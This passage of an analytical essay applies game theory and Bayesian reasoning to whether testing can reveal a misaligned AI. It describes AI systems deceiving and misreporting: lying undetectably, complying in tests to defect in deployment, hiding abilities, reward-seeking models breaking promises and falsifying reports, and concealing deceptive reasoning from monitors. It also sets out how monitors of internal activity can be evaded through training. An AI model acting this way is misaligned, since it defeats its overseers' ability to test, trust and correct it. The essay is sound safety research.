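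A lack of deference is also weak evidence of misalignment. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that shared the human's payoff did best by acting without asking half the time, so a developer who distrusted every AI that acted without asking would have rejected it.

### When a larger prize comes later

Random referrals deter a misaligned AI in this example because trust is worth less to it than the 22 it would lose by accepting them. If trust were worth 40, it would accept the referrals and wait. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) show how a later prize can destroy a separating equilibrium in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. An *oracle* is an AI that can only exchange messages with people. They mainly propose training friendly and hostile chess oracles, so that people can practise taking advice from a much stronger player that may want them to lose. A friendly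 oracle has trouble proving itself because a hostile one can send all the same messages.

They illustrate the problem with a simpler game. A player must open two of many doors. One hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. An oracle knows what is behind each door and suggests one before each choice. A friendly oracle wants the player to win as much as possible, and a hostile one as little as possible. To add some numbers, suppose that there are 100 doors, that the prizes are worth 10 and 2, and that the oracle is friendly with probability 0.9.

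In the separating equilibrium, a friendly oracle directs the player to the great prize first. A player who finds that prize also follows the second suggestion and collects 12 in all. A player who finds nothing stops listening and picks the second door at random, for an expected value of 12 ÷ 99, or about 0.12. A hostile oracle does better to reveal itself, because it could win the player's trust only by giving away 10 and could then withhold at most the small prize.

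Now suppose that one of the empty doors hides a trap, which takes 100 from the player but works only if the player opens it second. A hostile oracle will give away 10 for the chance to do 100 of damage. If every hostile oracle did so, a player who found the great prize would still be only 90 per cent confident that the oracle was friendly, and following the second suggestion would be worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2. Players would then ignore the second suggestion, and hostile oracles would be giving away 10 for nothing. Hostile oracles can therefore imitate friendly ones only some of the time, but the player can no longer be sure that the oracle is friendly.

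A sacrifice rules out a hostile type only if it exceeds what that type could gain later. Good conduct on small tasks sacrifices little, so it is weak evidence about how an AI will behave when it has more power. Developers can sometimes reduce what a hostile AI could gain later instead of demanding a larger sacrifice.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, analyse this option for an AI that advises on medical treatment. In their example, 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it and −1 for treating one who does not, so without further information it is best to treat nobody and get 0. The AI receives data on a trait that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and reports how the trait relates to the need for treatment.

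- **Best case:** The smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The payoff is 0.4 per patient.
- **Worst case:** The facts are the same, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. This agrees with the known average of 40 per cent, so nobody detects the lie. The larger group gets a treatment that none of them need, for a payoff of −0.6.

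Both types also pass a check of the report against the known average. Using the AI gains 0.4 in the best case and loses 0.6 in the worst. If the best case has a probability of 0.9 and the worst case 0.1, using the AI is worth 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3. It stops being worthwhile if the probability of the best case falls below 0.6.

Fudenberg and Liang find that a cautious designer should reveal only traits that pick out rare groups. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the trait separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest, a misaligned AI can cause at most 1 per cent to get the wrong treatment. This also limits an aligned AI to helping at most 1 per cent.

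### Tests that look like real use

In the opening example, the AI knew it was in a test. Suppose instead that it can't tell. A misaligned AI gets a payoff of 4 from complying with the developer's wishes, whether or not it is in a test. Defecting gets it 10 in real use but 0 in a test, where the developer rejects an AI that defects. If the AI puts the chance of a test at τ, its expected payoff from defecting is 10(1 − τ), which is more than 4 only if τ is below 0.6.

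At τ = 0.5, defecting is worth 5, so a misaligned AI defects and a test exposes it. Any AI that passes must therefore be aligned, and the posterior rises from 90 to 100 per cent. At τ = 0.7, defecting is worth only 3, so a misaligned AI complies and the posterior stays at 90 per cent. The misaligned AI also complies in real use while it remains unsure whether the stakes are real. Its objective has not changed, so it would defect if it became confident that they were.

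Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these the screening and disciplining effects. In their model, the developer gains G if a deployed AI complies and loses 1 if it defects. A misaligned AI gains R by defecting and loses 1 by complying, so it would rather stay unused than always comply. Both sides get 0 if the developer does not deploy it. The AI cannot distinguish tests from real use or remember earlier tests, so it complies with the same probability γ every time. If the developer deploys it only after N passes out of N, a misaligned AI chooses γ to maximise

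γᴺ × [(1 − γ)R − γ],

which gives γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R = 1 and a 90 per cent prior, the results are:

| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned AI complies each time | Chance that it passes every test | Posterior for an AI that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 5.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.04% | Over 99.99% |

More tests make a misaligned AI comply more often, but its chance of passing them all still falls towards zero.

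Sometimes the developer does even better by deploying a misaligned AI and keeping it in check. If R is 3, such an AI will accept deployment as long as it has to comply no more than three quarters of the time. With a pass mark just below that and a great many tests, it complies at about that rate in tests and in real use alike. If G is 2, deploying it is then worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 = 1.25 to the developer. With a 90 per cent prior, the most the developer can expect is about:

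- 1.925 if the AI cannot tell tests from real use and the developer can commit to the pass mark
- 1.8 if the AI cannot tell but the developer cannot commit
- 1.7 if the AI remembers earlier tests and the developer cannot commit

Without commitment, the developer would deploy a profitable misaligned AI whatever its test results, so the AI would have no reason to comply. The last figure is what the developer would get with no tests. An AI that remembers its past knows that the last possible stage must be real use, so it defects there. Working backwards, Chen and colleagues show that passing the earlier tests never lowers the probability of misalignment below the prior.

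They also prove that screening still works if the AI has some evidence about whether it is being tested, as long as nothing it could observe would rule out a test. The theorem shows what follows if the AI remains uncertain, but not whether developers can keep it uncertain.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about the AI. In its example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that it will then use 10,000 times, and initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50 per cent. In the last two rows below, a misaligned AI gains 1 from each defection in real use and nothing from complying.

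| Assumption about a misaligned AI | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that an AI that passes is misaligned | Its expected defections in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects 1% of the time | 0.004% | Under 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Strategic, cannot tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Strategic, always knows which is which | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

A safety argument based on the first row would treat 1,000 passes as nearly conclusive. In the third row, the same passes are worthless.

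In the second row, running more tests would make the AI defect less often, but would not lower the 37 per cent towards zero as it would in Chen and colleagues' model. This is because the AI here loses nothing by complying, whereas the AI in their model loses something. Chen and colleagues also show that if a misaligned AI prefers complying to staying unused, the developer can make it comply all the time. So whether extra tests help the developer detect a misaligned AI or only make it behave better depends on the AI's payoff from complying, which the developer may not know. Both results also require the developer to recognise a defection, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that no testing policy can be better than the evaluator's ability to detect harm.

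Tests of ability raise a different problem. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that an AI can hide an ability but cannot fake one. Under that assumption, a high score proves that the AI has the ability, but a low score may mean that the AI is hiding it.

### Whether models adapt to their judges

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a *grader*, often automated, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, whether or not its developer wants that behaviour. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave alike.

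Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the other copy, these preferences were the other way round. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints, or saved snapshots, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

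| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents: the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The design needed the leaders to disagree with the grader, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might have assumed that its developer shared it and followed it out of loyalty.

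We can use the same numbers to calculate when good behaviour is informative. Suppose 10 per cent of models are reward-seekers that behave like the later checkpoint, and the rest are aligned and keep their promises 95 per cent of the time. If a model believes that the grader rewards honesty, a kept promise raises the probability that the model is aligned only from 90 to 90.4 per cent. If it believes that the grader rewards finishing the task, a kept promise raises that probability to 98.5 per cent.

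Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless matters of coding style. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they report that the honesty result also held in a second test, where a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report. To check the method, they applied it to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and to a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The shift towards the grader's preference averaged 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one. This difference is consistent with the method measuring reward-seeking.

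This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on who it thinks is judging. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because developers add safety training before release and the main result comes from one training run. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets reduced promise-breaking at the earlier checkpoint, possibly because both drew attention to honesty.

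Safety training may not solve the problem, because it uses graders too. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

Current models are imperfect imitators. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models that covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud in simulated high-stakes work. A misaligned AI that suspected a test and was consistently trying to look trustworthy would not have done these things.

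### What a low-risk claim rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. Its main points include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

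METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

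Limited capability makes deployment safer without making the AI more likely to be aligned. In the opening example, reducing the possible damage from 200 to 50 raised the value of deployment from −11 to 4, while the posterior stayed at 90 per cent. This reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives, and it depends on tests of ability, which a misaligned AI may have a reason to fail. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

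METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, so a harsher review might never have appeared. That worry is less serious because this review is critical and Anthropic removed nothing from it.

### Whether trained models are strategic senders

The signalling models in this section assume that the AI has a fixed objective and chooses its behaviour to serve it. Trained AI systems may not fit either assumption. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goals may shift gradually when it works for a long time without supervision. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because the same model may think about graders when coding but not in ordinary conversation.

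Two types may also be too few. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The trap door would not tempt a model that wants only a high score on its current task, because it has no later prize to wait for, but a model that seeks approval now to gain influence later would behave like the hostile oracle.

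Kovařík and colleagues reply that an AI need only behave *as if* it were strategic. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits during tests and exceeded them on the road, though the cars had no objectives. People designed that deception, but selection can produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers tried to prevent simulated organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rates at certain times. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time. Training also selects for whatever scores well, so it could favour a model that behaves differently under observation, even if the model never reasons about doing so.

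The reply works for behaviour that training has had many chances to shape. It is less convincing for a rare opportunity unlike any training episode, where an AI would have to work out that defecting would benefit it. The o3 results suggest that training can make a model behave more like a strategic sender. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected its behaviour only slightly at the earlier checkpoint but greatly at the later one.

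Bayes' rule applies even when an AI is not reasoning strategically. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, asks whether the greater danger comes from AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals or from those that do so very rarely. Suppose 10 per cent of models behave badly on one input in 10,000, with no plan to deceive anyone, and the rest never do. A flawed model passes 1,000 typical tests about 90 per cent of the time, so a perfect record raises the probability that a model is sound only from 90 to 91 per cent. This record is almost as uninformative as it would be if flawed models were perfect imitators, but the remedy is different. Running many more tests or looking for unusual inputs would help, but hiding the tests would not.

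The observer must also account for drift. If tests establish a 98 per cent chance that an agent is aligned, and one aligned agent in twenty drifts out of alignment during a long job, the chance that the agent is still aligned at the end is about 93 per cent.

### Internal activity as a possible index

An observer who distrusts an AI's behaviour can turn to *interpretability* research, which tries to work out what a neural network is representing from its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings by Anthropic. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was affecting what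 the model did.

If a model can't adjust its internal activity to suit an observer, that activity is an index in Spence's sense, and the observer can use it without worrying about imitation. This is an inference from the definition, not something these findings establish. Spence's example of home ownership suggests a further condition, because a house was an index only while nobody had enough reason to buy one for show. Training a model until a monitor stops raising alarms would turn the index into a signal, because it rewards any change that stops the alarms, even one that leaves the model's objective the same.

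As a related warning, Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model stopped showing the reasoning but kept the behaviour. That reasoning was written text, which is easier to change than internal activity, and Kovařík and colleagues accept that interpretability may be harder to deceive than standard benchmarks. To preserve the index, a developer could keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checking.

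Even a true index is useful only if its readings differ between aligned and misaligned models. An aligned model may also be aware of a grader, so that awareness alone does not show misalignment. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 60 per cent of misaligned models and 5 per cent of aligned ones. If the prior probability that a model is aligned is 90 per cent, silence raises it to about 96 per cent and an alarm lowers it to 43 per cent. To measure the two alarm rates, researchers need models whose objectives they already know. They can train such models, as Højmark and colleagues did to check their method, but the rates may be different for a model that acquired its objective by accident.
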